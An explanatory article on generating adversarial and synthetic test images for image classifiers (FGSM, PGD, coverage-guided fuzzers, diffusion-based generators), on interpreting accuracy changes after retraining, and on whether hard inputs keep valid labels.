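# Retraining image classifiers on synthetic inputs that lower their accuracy

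## Two models, several test sets and what "accuracy" refers to

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scan or the type of a traffic sign. To find where a classifier fails, engineers often make test pictures instead of collecting them. They rotate a photograph, add fog, change its pixels slightly or generate a new picture, and keep the ones the classifier gets wrong. Many engineers then add pictures like these to the training data and retrain the classifier. Measured accuracy falls during testing, and after retraining it sometimes rises and sometimes falls further. Most apparent contradictions between reports of these changes arise because "accuracy" refers to different models or different sets of pictures.

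### The classifier and its ordinary test

Most classifiers in this research are neural networks. A network has many adjustable values, called weights, which it uses with an image's pixels to compute a probability for every label on the list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Setting the weights requires a training set, which is a collection of images with correct labels, and a loss, which is a formula for how badly the network did on one image. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. A training algorithm works out which way to move each weight to reduce the average loss, moves all the weights a little, and repeats this many times over the whole training set.

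A large network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly. Developers therefore hold back an original test set of real, unaltered images that are not used in training. The network's original accuracy, which papers often call clean or standard accuracy, is the share of these images that it classifies correctly. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), a study of automatic test generation, started from four networks whose original accuracy ranged from 74.00% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, to 99.69% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

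Accuracy measures only whether the top label is right. The loss also depends on how confident the network is, so an image that it labels correctly by a narrow margin counts fully toward accuracy but still has a high loss. Programs that search for difficult images use this difference.

### One fall, one rise

A hard synthetic input is an altered or generated image chosen because a given model misclassifies it or is unsure of it. Vekariya and colleagues made theirs from test images that the network had classified correctly. Their program changed the brightness or added fog, rain or blur, and kept the images that the network then misclassified. The four networks' accuracy averaged 2.82% on these images, compared with an original average of 91.4%.

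The 2.82% accuracy is so low because the test images were selected from the networks' own mistakes, on which any model scores close to zero. It doesn't measure how often the networks fail in fog. The researchers then retrained the networks and tested them on hard images kept out of the retraining, where their average accuracy was 80.36%. The fall from 91.4% to 2.82% therefore compares one model's accuracy on two test sets, while the rise to 80.36% compares the original and retrained models on hard images.

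Retraining here means training a finished model again on data that include synthetic inputs. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (2022) compares three ways to do this: training from scratch on the enlarged training set, continuing from the old weights on the enlarged set, and continuing from the old weights on the added inputs alone. The practice is about as old as the tools for testing these models, which include *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) for classifiers and *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) for steering models.

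### Stored and regenerated hard sets

A retrained model will do well on the images it trained on. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) attributes this to memorisation and concludes that developers should retest on images that the old model also got wrong but that were not used in retraining. Developers usually split the failures into a training set and a test set. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) describes training on 80% of a collection of generated failures, after which the classifier got nearly 90% of the rest right. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) holds out a random 10%. A stored hard set consists of hard inputs that engineers made against the old model and kept for later tests.

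A stored hard set is biased against the old model because its inputs were selected using that model's errors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this bias in language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Test questions that people had collected with one model in the loop lowered scores broadly, but lowered that model's score disproportionately. A new network can therefore recover some accuracy on a stored hard set merely because it is a different network. A careful experimenter would also retrain a copy on an equal number of ordinary images, test it on the same stored set, and attribute to the hard inputs only the gain beyond that copy's.

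The other check is to run the generator again on the retrained model. This produces a regenerated hard set, which can reveal failures that the stored set no longer contains. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives an example from outside classification. After retraining, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft performed consistently across the day, but a new search settled, after around 1,200 simulated runs, on conditions in which it still failed.

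A regenerated hard set needs a fixed procedure. If the generator keeps only failures, every model has zero accuracy on the set, whether it is good or bad. Engineers can instead start from a fixed list of images, keep one altered version of each whether or not the model classifies it correctly, and hold the perturbation budget (the largest change the generator may make) constant. Alternatively, they can count how many calls to the image generator and the classifier it takes to find a failure. In the experiments of *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models*, it took hundreds to thousands. A retrained model that doubled that number would have improved, even though its accuracy on the failures found would still be zero.

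### Two invented cases

The figures in this table are invented. One team has a fruit classifier and another has a bird classifier. Each team has 10,000 original test images and another 1,000 real photographs from which to generate hard inputs. For each of these photographs, the generator tries many alterations within a fixed budget and keeps the version on which the model's loss is highest. People have checked that the resulting images are valid, meaning that they would still give each image the label it carries. The retraining inputs come from other photographs.

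| Invented case | Test set | Model before retraining | Model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit classifier | Original test set | 92% | 93% |
| Fruit classifier | Stored hard set (made against the old model) | 40% | 75% |
| Fruit classifier | Regenerated hard set (made against the retrained model) | 57% | 60% |
| Bird classifier | Original test set | 92% | 88% |
| Bird classifier | Stored hard set (made against the old model) | 40% | 85% |
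| Bird classifier | Regenerated hard set (made against the retrained model) | 58% | 46% |

The old models score 40% on the stored sets rather than zero because the generator kept the worst version of every photograph, even when that version did not produce an error.

The fairest test of resistance uses images made to defeat the model being tested. On that test, the fruit classifier's accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the bird classifier's from 40% to 46%. The bird classifier scores higher on the stored hard set, 85% against 75%, so that result alone would rank the two teams in the wrong order. Most of the bird classifier's gain was specific to the stored hard set, and it now gets 400 more of its original test images wrong.

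Both old models score far above 40% on the regenerated sets, even though the models are unchanged, because those images were generated to lower a different network's accuracy. In the bird case, the old model even scores higher than the retrained one on the regenerated set, but this is not evidence that the old model is more robust.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported figures for all of these comparisons in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and shifted every pixel of each image by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss. They trained one network on ordinary digits and another on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, making fresh alterations as the weights changed, rather than retraining a finished model. The ordinary network correctly classified 10.6% of the images made against it and 59.1% of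 those made against the other network, so changing the target alone can change a score a lot. The network trained on the mixture correctly classified 80.4% of the images made against the ordinary network and 82.1% of those made against itself.

In that experiment, the regenerated images were slightly easier for the new network than the stored ones, whereas in the invented cases they were harder. This result calls for caution because the generator took a single step, guided by a linear approximation of the loss. A more thorough search might have found errors that it missed, and the program that generates a hard set limits how difficult the set can be.

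Accuracy on the original test set also improved slightly. The error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of the 10,000 in MNIST's test set. Goodfellow and colleagues got a more convincing result with a larger network, whose error fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five training runs.

### Percentage points and relative change

The fruit classifier's accuracy on its stored hard set rises from 40% to 75%, a difference of 35 percentage points. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives this unit for comparing one percentage with another. The relative increase is (75 ÷ 40 − 1) × 100, or 87.5%, by the formula in Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021). An author could also report the same result as a fall in errors from 60% to 25% of the images, a relative drop of 58.3%. Authors do not always state which measure they are using.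 The improvement of "up to 46%" that Tian and colleagues reported for DeepTest is a relative fall in a steering model's squared error, from 0.13 to 0.07. Differences between accuracies are best given in percentage points, along with the starting value.

### Two meanings of "trade-off"

In this area, "trade-off" may refer to either of two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

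The images that lower measured accuracy most are not necessarily the ones that improve a retrained model most. Vekariya and colleagues show this on CIFAR-100, where they compared rules for picking which image to alter next. A rule from an older tool, TensorFuzz, favored recently altered images and used at most 10.3% of the available starting images. The researchers' own rule limited how many times the program could alter any one image and its descendants, and it used up to 99.40%. The network had misclassified every image that either rule produced, so the drop in accuracy before retraining could hardly have distinguished the two collections. Retraining on the TensorFuzz collection lowered accuracy on the original images by 42.77 percentage points, while retraining on the researchers' collection raised it by 3.42. On held-out hard images, accuracy rose by about 24 points with the TensorFuzz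 collection and 84 with the researchers'.

The original-accuracy figures have a weakness because the starting images came from the original test set, so the retrained networks had already seen altered copies of images they were tested on. This does not explain away the rise of 3.42 points. Only the 7,400 images that the old network already got right served as starting points, and the retrained network got about 7,742 right, so at least 342 of its successes were on images that had never been altered for training. But the overlap may have helped the retrained network keep the old successes, and a loss that would appear on new photographs could be missing from the published figure.

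Damaged images can produce the same kind of mismatch. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) reports that retraining on failures from two tools lowered test accuracy. Its explanation is that the alterations had broken up the objects in the pictures, so the labels no longer fitted. The number of failures was also a poor guide to accuracy after retraining. TensorFuzz triggered fewer failures than another tool, DeepHunter, but retraining on them led to similar accuracy.

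The other trade-off is between test sets, after the choice of inputs is settled. Retraining may gain on hard inputs and lose on original ones, as it does for the invented bird classifier. The traffic-sign network of Vekariya and colleagues is a real instance, with a gain of 76.81 percentage points on hard images and a loss of roughly 2 to 3 on the original test set. But the loss is not inevitable. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) reports that retraining on worst-case pixel changes raised scores on original data for every combination of dataset and network except one. (Its measure is F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.)

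When retraining lowers accuracy on ordinary images, how much that matters depends on the mix of images the model receives in use. Let h be the share of hard images among those the bird classifier receives. If the hard images resemble the stored hard set, retraining adds 45 × h percentage points to overall accuracy and subtracts 4 × (1 − h), so it raises overall accuracy when h is above 4/49, or about 8%. If an attacker makes the hard images against whichever model is running, the gain is only 6 × h, and h must be above 40% for retraining to raise overall accuracy.

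A steady or rising total can also hide new errors. *NeuRecover* (2022), which compares retraining with more targeted ways of repairing a network, describes a shuffling effect in which retraining corrects the model's output on many images but makes it wrong on many others, even within a single class. The fruit classifier's 100 extra correct images might be the result of 300 repaired and 200 newly wrong. A developer who had already checked the risks of the old model's errors would then have 200 new errors to examine.

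## How inputs that a network gets wrong are generated

A program that makes hard synthetic inputs needs a rule for what it may change in an image and a method for searching the permitted changes. It may sample them at random or use the network's internal values to find errors. The rule and the search method both affect how many errors a developer finds, what the retraining data look like, and how far measured accuracy falls. A low accuracy score therefore depends on the search as well as the network.

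### Changing pixels by following the loss

The computation that shows which way to move each weight during training also works for pixels. With the weights fixed, it gives each pixel a number that is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. These numbers form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used for their altered digits, makes a single move:

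x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its label and ε is the perturbation budget. The sign function turns each positive number in the gradient into +1 and each negative number into −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by ε, even if its gradient is small.

An invented classifier has two labels and takes an image of three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies the pixels by the weights 4, −3 and 1, adds the results to get a score s, and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) has a score of 1.0, so the correct label gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss rises when the score falls, so the gradient's signs (minus, plus, minus) are opposite to those of the weights. With ε = 0.15, FGSM produces the image (0.35, 0.55, 0.05). Its score is −0.2, the probability of the correct label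 is 0.45, the loss is 0.80, and the classifier now picks the other label.

The score fell by 0.15 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 1.2. Every pixel contributes to that sum, so the same limit on the change to each pixel allows a larger fall in a larger image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if the weights averaged 0.1 in size, changing each value by 0.01 could move the score by about 3. Changes too small to notice can therefore make a classifier with high original accuracy misclassify images.

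In a deep network the gradient changes on the way to the edge of the budget, so a more thorough search takes small steps and recomputes it each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Its aim, as Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, write it, is to find the change δ that maximizes L(h(x + δ), y), where h is the network and the size of δ may not exceed ε. When the budget limits each pixel separately, the loop is:

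1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of the budget. If it is outside the range of valid pixel values, move it back inside.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With α = 0.06 in the example above, the first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.44, then 0.38, then 0.32, which the third instruction corrects to 0.35. All three pixels end at the same values as with FGSM, because the gradient of this simple classifier never changes sign. With a real network, the two methods usually produce different images, and the PGD image usually has the higher loss.

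The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Harel-Canada and colleagues also used, sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input. It minimizes that size together with a term that falls as the network approaches an error, so it tends to produce a small change that is just large enough to cause an error. All three methods need the network's gradients, which a developer testing their own model has but an outside attacker may not.

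### Rotation, blur and fog

Few cameras would produce the pixel patterns that result from these attacks, so many testing tools use transformations that imitate real conditions. DeepTest, the tool for steering models, changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. Its blur filters replace each pixel with a value computed from its neighbors, in the simplest case their average. Rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing move pixels to new positions. A rotation by an angle q sends the point (a, b) to (a cos q − b sin q, a sin q + b cos q). DeepTest adds fog and rain with photo-editing filters.

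Most of these transformations have only one or two adjustable numbers, so the budget is a range, such as rotations of 3 to 30 degrees. A program can draw a setting from the range at random, or it can try many settings and keep the one with the highest loss. Trying more settings can lower measured accuracy even though the model stays the same. If a classifier errs on 6% of random settings and its errors are independent, its accuracy is 94% on one random setting per photograph, 54% (0.94¹⁰) on the worst of ten, and about 5% on the worst of fifty. Real errors cluster on the same difficult photographs, so accuracy falls more slowly than this.

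A gradient can also guide the search among transformations. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues computed a gradient for every pixel, but their lighting rule changed all pixels by the same amount, brightening or darkening the image according to the gradient's average. A second rule confined the changes to one small rectangle, to imitate an object blocking part of the lens. A third let the program darken several tiny patches, to imitate dirt.

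### Neuron coverage as a guide to the search

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. The measure is nearly useless for neural networks, since the same code runs for every image. In the networks that Pei and colleagues examined, ten random inputs were enough to run every line.

They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines numbers from the layer before it into one output, and it counts as active when that output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T and a network with neurons N:

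neuron coverage = (number of neurons in N with an output above t for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons in N)

With t = 0.75, ten random inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in the digit networks and at most 1.5% in the networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Pei and colleagues reasoned that an image which activates unused neurons exercises rules that earlier tests missed. They had some evidence that activation is related to an image's content. In a digit-classification network with 268 neurons, two images with the same label shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for two images with different labels. But coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. Harel-Canada and colleagues give a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

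DeepTest uses neuron coverage to choose which transformations to combine. It applies two transformations to a starting image and checks whether the result activates any neuron that no earlier image activated. If so, it keeps the new image, alters it further, and puts the two transformations in a queue for reuse. If not, it tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts it moves on to another image.

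DeepTest assumes that fog or a small rotation should hardly change the steering angle, since coverage does not show whether the steering model has made a mistake. It reports an error when the model's angle differs from the one a human driver chose by more than a set tolerance. Raising that tolerance from one to ten times the models' ordinary squared error reduced the number of errors reported in rain from 6,133 to 63.

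*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) applies coverage guidance to classifiers, where the check is simpler because the label should not change at all. It uses eight transformations: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. The program often alters images it has already altered, so changes can accumulate until nobody could recognize the object. To limit this, it allows only one geometric transformation in any chain of alterations. The other transformations may repeat, within limits. If the share of changed pixels is below a set threshold, those pixels may change by any amount, but otherwise every change must stay under a fixed fraction of the full pixel range. DeepHunter measures these changes against the image produced by the geometric transformation, because a rotation moves almost every pixel and would make a comparison with the original meaningless.

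The program keeps a pool of image batches and favors those it has used less often. Within a batch, it makes more alterations to images with more of their budget left. Altered images that the network misclassifies go into the collection of failures. The correctly classified images form a new batch, which joins the pool only if it raises coverage.

DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a sequence of alterations that maximizes coverage, according to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

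### Making several networks disagree

DeepXplore has a different way of recognizing errors. It runs several networks built for the same task, and when they give different labels to one image, at least one of them must be wrong. The program starts from an image to which all the networks give the same label c. It picks one network j and one inactive neuron n at random, and then changes the image step by step to increase

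Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The sum rewards the other networks for keeping the original label, the middle term rewards network j for abandoning it, and the last term rewards activation of the unused neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. With three networks, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, an image to which all three give 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version leaves two networks at 0.85 and takes the third down to 0.3, the score rises to 1.4. The program stops when the predicted labels differ, records the newly active neurons and takes the next starting image.

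From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements with the majority label for each of three ImageNet networks, and between 827 and 1,968 for each of three digit networks. A disagreement is not always an error by the network that differs, because the majority may be wrong.

The method also misses any error that all the networks share, and it works poorly when the networks are alike. When Pei and colleagues compared two copies of a digit network whose training sets differed by a single image, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average. A developer also needs to have comparable networks available. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) objects that testing against several networks cannot scale to state-of-the-art models, which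 seems too strong for its time, since one of DeepXplore's ImageNet networks had 94,059 neurons.

### Whether higher coverage finds more or better failures

DeepXplore's results suggest that aiming for neuron coverage reduces the number of failures found. Pei and colleagues ran the program on digits three times with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0). The term raised neuron coverage by a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776.

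They considered this a good trade-off because the images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between each generated image and its starting image. The program could change only the lighting in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness and does not show that the failures differed more from one another.

Xie and colleagues compared plain neuron coverage with five finer measures by running DeepHunter for 24 hours in each case. Some of the finer measures count a neuron only when its output leaves its usual range, and others are based on which neurons are the most or least active. Across seven networks, DeepHunter found about 19,500 distinct failures using plain coverage and between 34,600 and 54,200 using each of the finer measures. With plain coverage, it found none on the ResNet-20 network.

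The ResNet-20 result arose because no new image raised plain coverage after 24 batches, so no altered images joined the pool. The program could then only make single alterations to images already there, and under DeepHunter's cautious limits on alteration these rarely caused an error. On LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, plain coverage instead found more failures than any other measure. The comparison did not include a search without coverage guidance, so we can't tell from it how many failures any of the six measures added.

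Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether neuron coverage is related to errors. They added a term to the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks that penalizes activity concentrated in a few neurons, which raises coverage as the attack proceeds. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images each, for six classifiers and two steering models. For each model, attack and threshold, they then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused an error.

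Only two of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and both came from the same digit classifier. Another 33 were negative. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images with the coverage term switched off, 53% when its weight was 1, and 35% at its highest weight. Exceptions included the photograph classifier ResNet56, for which five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59.

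An attack that must both fool the network and raise coverage would probably succeed less often as coverage gets more weight, even if coverage itself did no harm. The falling success rate is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, and Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation. Still, a coverage-guided generator that adds such a term faces the same trade-off, so the result is relevant to anyone designing one.

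Of 64 correlations between coverage and two automatic measures of how natural an image looks, only one strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images, while 44 went the other way. Higher coverage also tended to concentrate the network's answers on fewer labels. Some labels activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards them. A retraining set built this way could therefore contain many examples of the same few confusions.

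These results give little reason to choose retraining inputs by plain neuron coverage. In DeepHunter, searches guided by the finer measures found more failures, but without an unguided search for comparison, it is unclear how much the guidance helped.

### Searching inside an image generator

A generative model can produce pictures with new poses, backgrounds or objects. One type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Nearby vectors usually give similar pictures, so a small change to the vector might turn a dog's head or change the light. DeepWalk, the tool from *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, represents an image as a latent vector, moves it in chosen directions and tests the classifier on the resulting pictures.

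Mimicry, another GAN-based tool, targets a particular wrong label. As Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) describe in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, it generates a picture from a latent vector and records the classifier's second most likely label. It then draws another latent vector that produces a picture of that second class, and searches mixtures of the two vectors for one whose picture changes the classifier's predicted label. The risk is that this picture really does look like the second class, which would make the new label correct.

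Diffusion models produce more detailed pictures. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, often guided by a text prompt or a class label. GIFTbench uses this process to search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It keeps a population of latent representations, combines pairs of them and adds noise, then selects those that bring the classifier closer to an error. Other generators steer the denoising towards pictures that the classifier is unsure about but doesn't necessarily get wrong.

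Weissl and colleagues propose HyNeA, which uses gradients instead of trial and error. It has a pretrained diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, and a trainable copy of parts of that model. The copy feeds into the original through connections whose weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate a picture from noise and, for ImageNet, check that the classifier recognizes the intended class.
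2. Pass the classifier's prediction to the trainable copy as a control signal.
3. Compute a loss with two equally weighted parts. One is the pixel distance from the initial picture, and the other is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label.
4. Trace this loss back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust the copy's weights slightly to reduce it.
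5. Generate the picture again and repeat until the classifier's answer changes.

HyNeA adapts the copy separately for every picture, so it doesn't need a collection of earlier failures to learn from. This takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to trace the loss through the entire denoising process at once.

Weissl and colleagues state that HyNeA finds 20–100% more relevant failure-inducing cases than earlier generators in a comparable time. The size of the advantage depends on the task and on what counts as relevant. When they generated 100 images per method for each of three ImageNet classifiers, HyNeA and GIFTbench both caused an error every time, and Mimicry did so in 82% to 95% of cases.

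On ImageNet, HyNeA and GIFTbench differed in which errors they caused. With HyNeA, the classifier's new answer was always one of the two labels it had ranked highest for the initial picture, whereas with GIFTbench it fell outside those two labels in 75% to 84% of cases. On celebrity portraits, where the classifier judged attributes such as glasses or a smile, HyNeA did find more failures. It succeeded in every case, compared with 47% for GIFTbench and 1% for Mimicry.

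HyNeA was faster than either competitor on ImageNet, taking between 64 and 98 seconds per picture on average, but slower than Mimicry on the portraits, where it took 221 seconds compared with Mimicry's 52. A small group of raters judged that 78.7% of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures still showed the original class, so some of the apparent failures may not be failures.

### How far accuracy falls, and what the fall measures

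The searches lower measured accuracy by very different amounts. The middle column of the table gives the rule for which images count towards the final score.

| Search | Images counted | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One FGSM step on handwritten digits (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Every altered digit | 99.06% → 10.6% |
| Brightness, fog, rain and blur (Vekariya and colleagues) | Only images that the network got wrong | 91.4% → 2.82% |
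| DeepHunter's transformations, scored on a less-trained version of the same network, VGG-16 (Xie and colleagues) | Only images that the fully trained version got right | 100% → 78.0–86.0% |
| HyNeA on ImageNet classes (Weissl and colleagues) | The picture at which each search stopped | 100% → 0% |

Much of this spread comes from the rules for keeping images. HyNeA's search stops at the first error, so the number of tries is more informative than the score of 0%. The search took an average of about 17 tries against ViT-L-16 and about 25 against each of the other two classifiers. This comparison is still loose, because the number of tries varied from image to image by as much as the averages themselves.

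ImageNet-D, a collection of generated photographs, shows how effective selection alone can be. To make it, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024, *ImageNet-D*) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of everyday objects combined with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. A version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, correctly classified 94% to 96% of all the resulting pictures, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

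Zhang and colleagues then kept only pictures that four models all misclassified, and paid people to check them. The errors transferred well to other models: ten classifiers that had played no part in the selection had accuracies between 8% and 22% on the 4,835 remaining pictures, compared with 62% to 72% on ImageNet. The largest fall was 60.14 percentage points, from 72.14% to 12.00%.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Another version of CLIP scored 67.95% on the full set of photographs, 21.9% on ImageNet-D and 11.09% on the photographs that the four models had misclassified. The selected photographs were even harder than the generated pictures, so the low scores on ImageNet-D don't show that the model is bad at generated pictures or strange backgrounds in general. As Zhang and colleagues raised the number of models in the filter from one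 to eight, the accuracy of models outside the filter kept falling, though more slowly after four.

Among models that answer questions about images, LLaVa scored 49.65% on ImageNet-D and MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96%. These scores are not comparable with those of the classifiers, because the question-answering models had to choose between the correct label and only one wrong label. Guessing would have scored 50%, so LLaVa did no better than chance. All of these scores date from 2024, and newer models may do much better on the same pictures.

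As with the invented bird classifier, how much hard images lower accuracy in use depends on how common they are, which a search for failures does not measure. Suppose a classifier gets only 12% of images right when an object has an unlikely background, and one image in 1,000 is of this kind. Those images lower its overall accuracy by less than 0.09 percentage points. If a camera always points at such a background, the same weakness would affect every picture it takes.

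## Whether a hard input still deserves its label

Testing and retraining both depend on the labels of hard synthetic inputs. A wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error in testing, and it pushes the weights towards a wrong answer in retraining. A search for failures tends to pick out images that no longer show the class on their label.

### Why wrong labels collect among the failures

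Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and 50 of them no longer show the class on their label. Some clearly show something else, and others show nothing recognizable. The classifier's answer doesn't match the label on any of them, so all 50 count as errors. The classifier also errs on 10% of the other 950 images, which adds 95 errors. Its measured accuracy is 85.5%, although its accuracy on the 950 correctly labeled images is 90%.

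An engineer who keeps only the failures gets 145 images, and 50 of these (34%) have the wrong label, compared with 5% of the whole set. More generally, if a share m of the images has lost its class and the classifier errs on a share e of the rest, the mislabeled share of the failures is

m ÷ (m + (1 − m) · e)

With m at 5%, this share is 15% for a classifier that errs on 30% of valid images, 34% for one that errs on 10%, and 84% for one that errs on 1%. So the better the classifier, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are labeling errors. Riccio and Tonella (2022) mention in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that people in their earlier experiment were more likely to find the failures invalid when the generator had targeted a high-quality model, which fits this pattern.

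The harm that wrong labels do to retraining depends on what else is in the training data. If the engineer adds the 145 failures to 10,000 correctly labeled images, about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. If the engineer continues training on the failures alone, 34% are wrong. Mislabeled images also tend to change the weights more than correctly labeled ones. If a clear 1 is labeled "5" and the network gives "5" a probability of 0.01, its loss on that image is 4.6, well above its loss on any digit that it classifies correctly.

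### Labeling without people

Most generators give the new image the same label as its source. This works if the alteration is mild, but DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some images almost completely white or black.

DeepXplore originally took its labels from a majority vote of the networks under test, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be correct. Pei and colleagues labeled 100 images this way and added them to 60,000 training digits. The assumption is weaker here because the search keeps only images on which the networks disagree. Suppose three networks choose between two labels and each errs independently on a share e of the images. The chance that one network is wrong and two are right is 3e(1 − e)², and the chance that two are wrong and one is right is 3e²(1 − e). The majority is therefore wrong on a share e of the disagreements. If e is 10%, the vote mislabels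 2.8% of all images but 10% of the disagreements. If the images are hard enough that e is 40%, it mislabels 40% of the disagreements. Networks trained on the same data don't err independently, so the real rates will differ. A vote also can't reject an image, so it may label one that shows nothing recognizable.

With a generative model, the label can be the class that the engineer requested, but it may no longer fit once a search has altered the picture. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used Mimicry's method of mixing in a rival class until the classifier changed its prediction. Two people then judged 25 of the resulting handwritten digits and found that 11 were still valid examples of the requested digit. The count was 13 of 25 for small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 23 of 25 for pictures of clothing.

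### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella ran a larger check, with 220 paid raters and five generators. Each generator produced 100 failures from handwritten digits and 100 from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from photographs. Four generators also produced 20 each for ImageNet. All the digits and house numbers should have shown a 5, and all the ImageNet pictures a pizza.

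Two people judged each image. For the digits and house numbers, they could choose any of the ten digits or answer that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can assign it to any of the classifier's classes, which is a weaker condition than keeping its own label. The table lists such images as recognizable and shows the two conditions separately.

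| Generator | Digits: recognizable / of these, label kept | House numbers: recognizable / of these, label kept | ImageNet: recognizable / of these, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (lighting changes and patches) | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz (faint pixel noise) | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad (random steps in a latent vector) | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
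| Feature Perturbations (changes inside a generative model) | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus (reshaped outlines) | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's images of house numbers looked convincing, but most showed a different digit from their label. Multiplying Sinvad's two percentages suggests that about 8% of the images were valid. A developer who counted all 100 as failures would have marked many answers wrong that may have been right.

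The results for house numbers are less certain than the others. The raters disagreed on 24% to 32% of each generator's images, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those, which were probably the most ambiguous. The photographs are also small and sometimes include neighboring digits. Half of DLFuzz's recognizable house numbers lost their label, which is surprising because DLFuzz adds only faint noise. Some of the original photographs may have been just as hard to read, but the study has no ratings of unaltered house numbers.

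The study tested only one label per dataset, and a 5 may be easier or harder to turn into another digit than a 1. It also didn't test majority voting, because Riccio and Tonella changed DeepXplore to target a single network.

### Filters that compare images with the training data

Human checks are slow, so some researchers use another network as a filter. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. A VAE trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data.

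In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE instead of human judges to check images from three generators. They set the cutoff where it best separated real digits from pictures of clothing, and real house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The VAE filter rejected 42% of the generated images on average. Rejected images achieved at least as much neuron coverage as accepted ones in 72% of comparisons, so searching for coverage is unlikely to exclude them.

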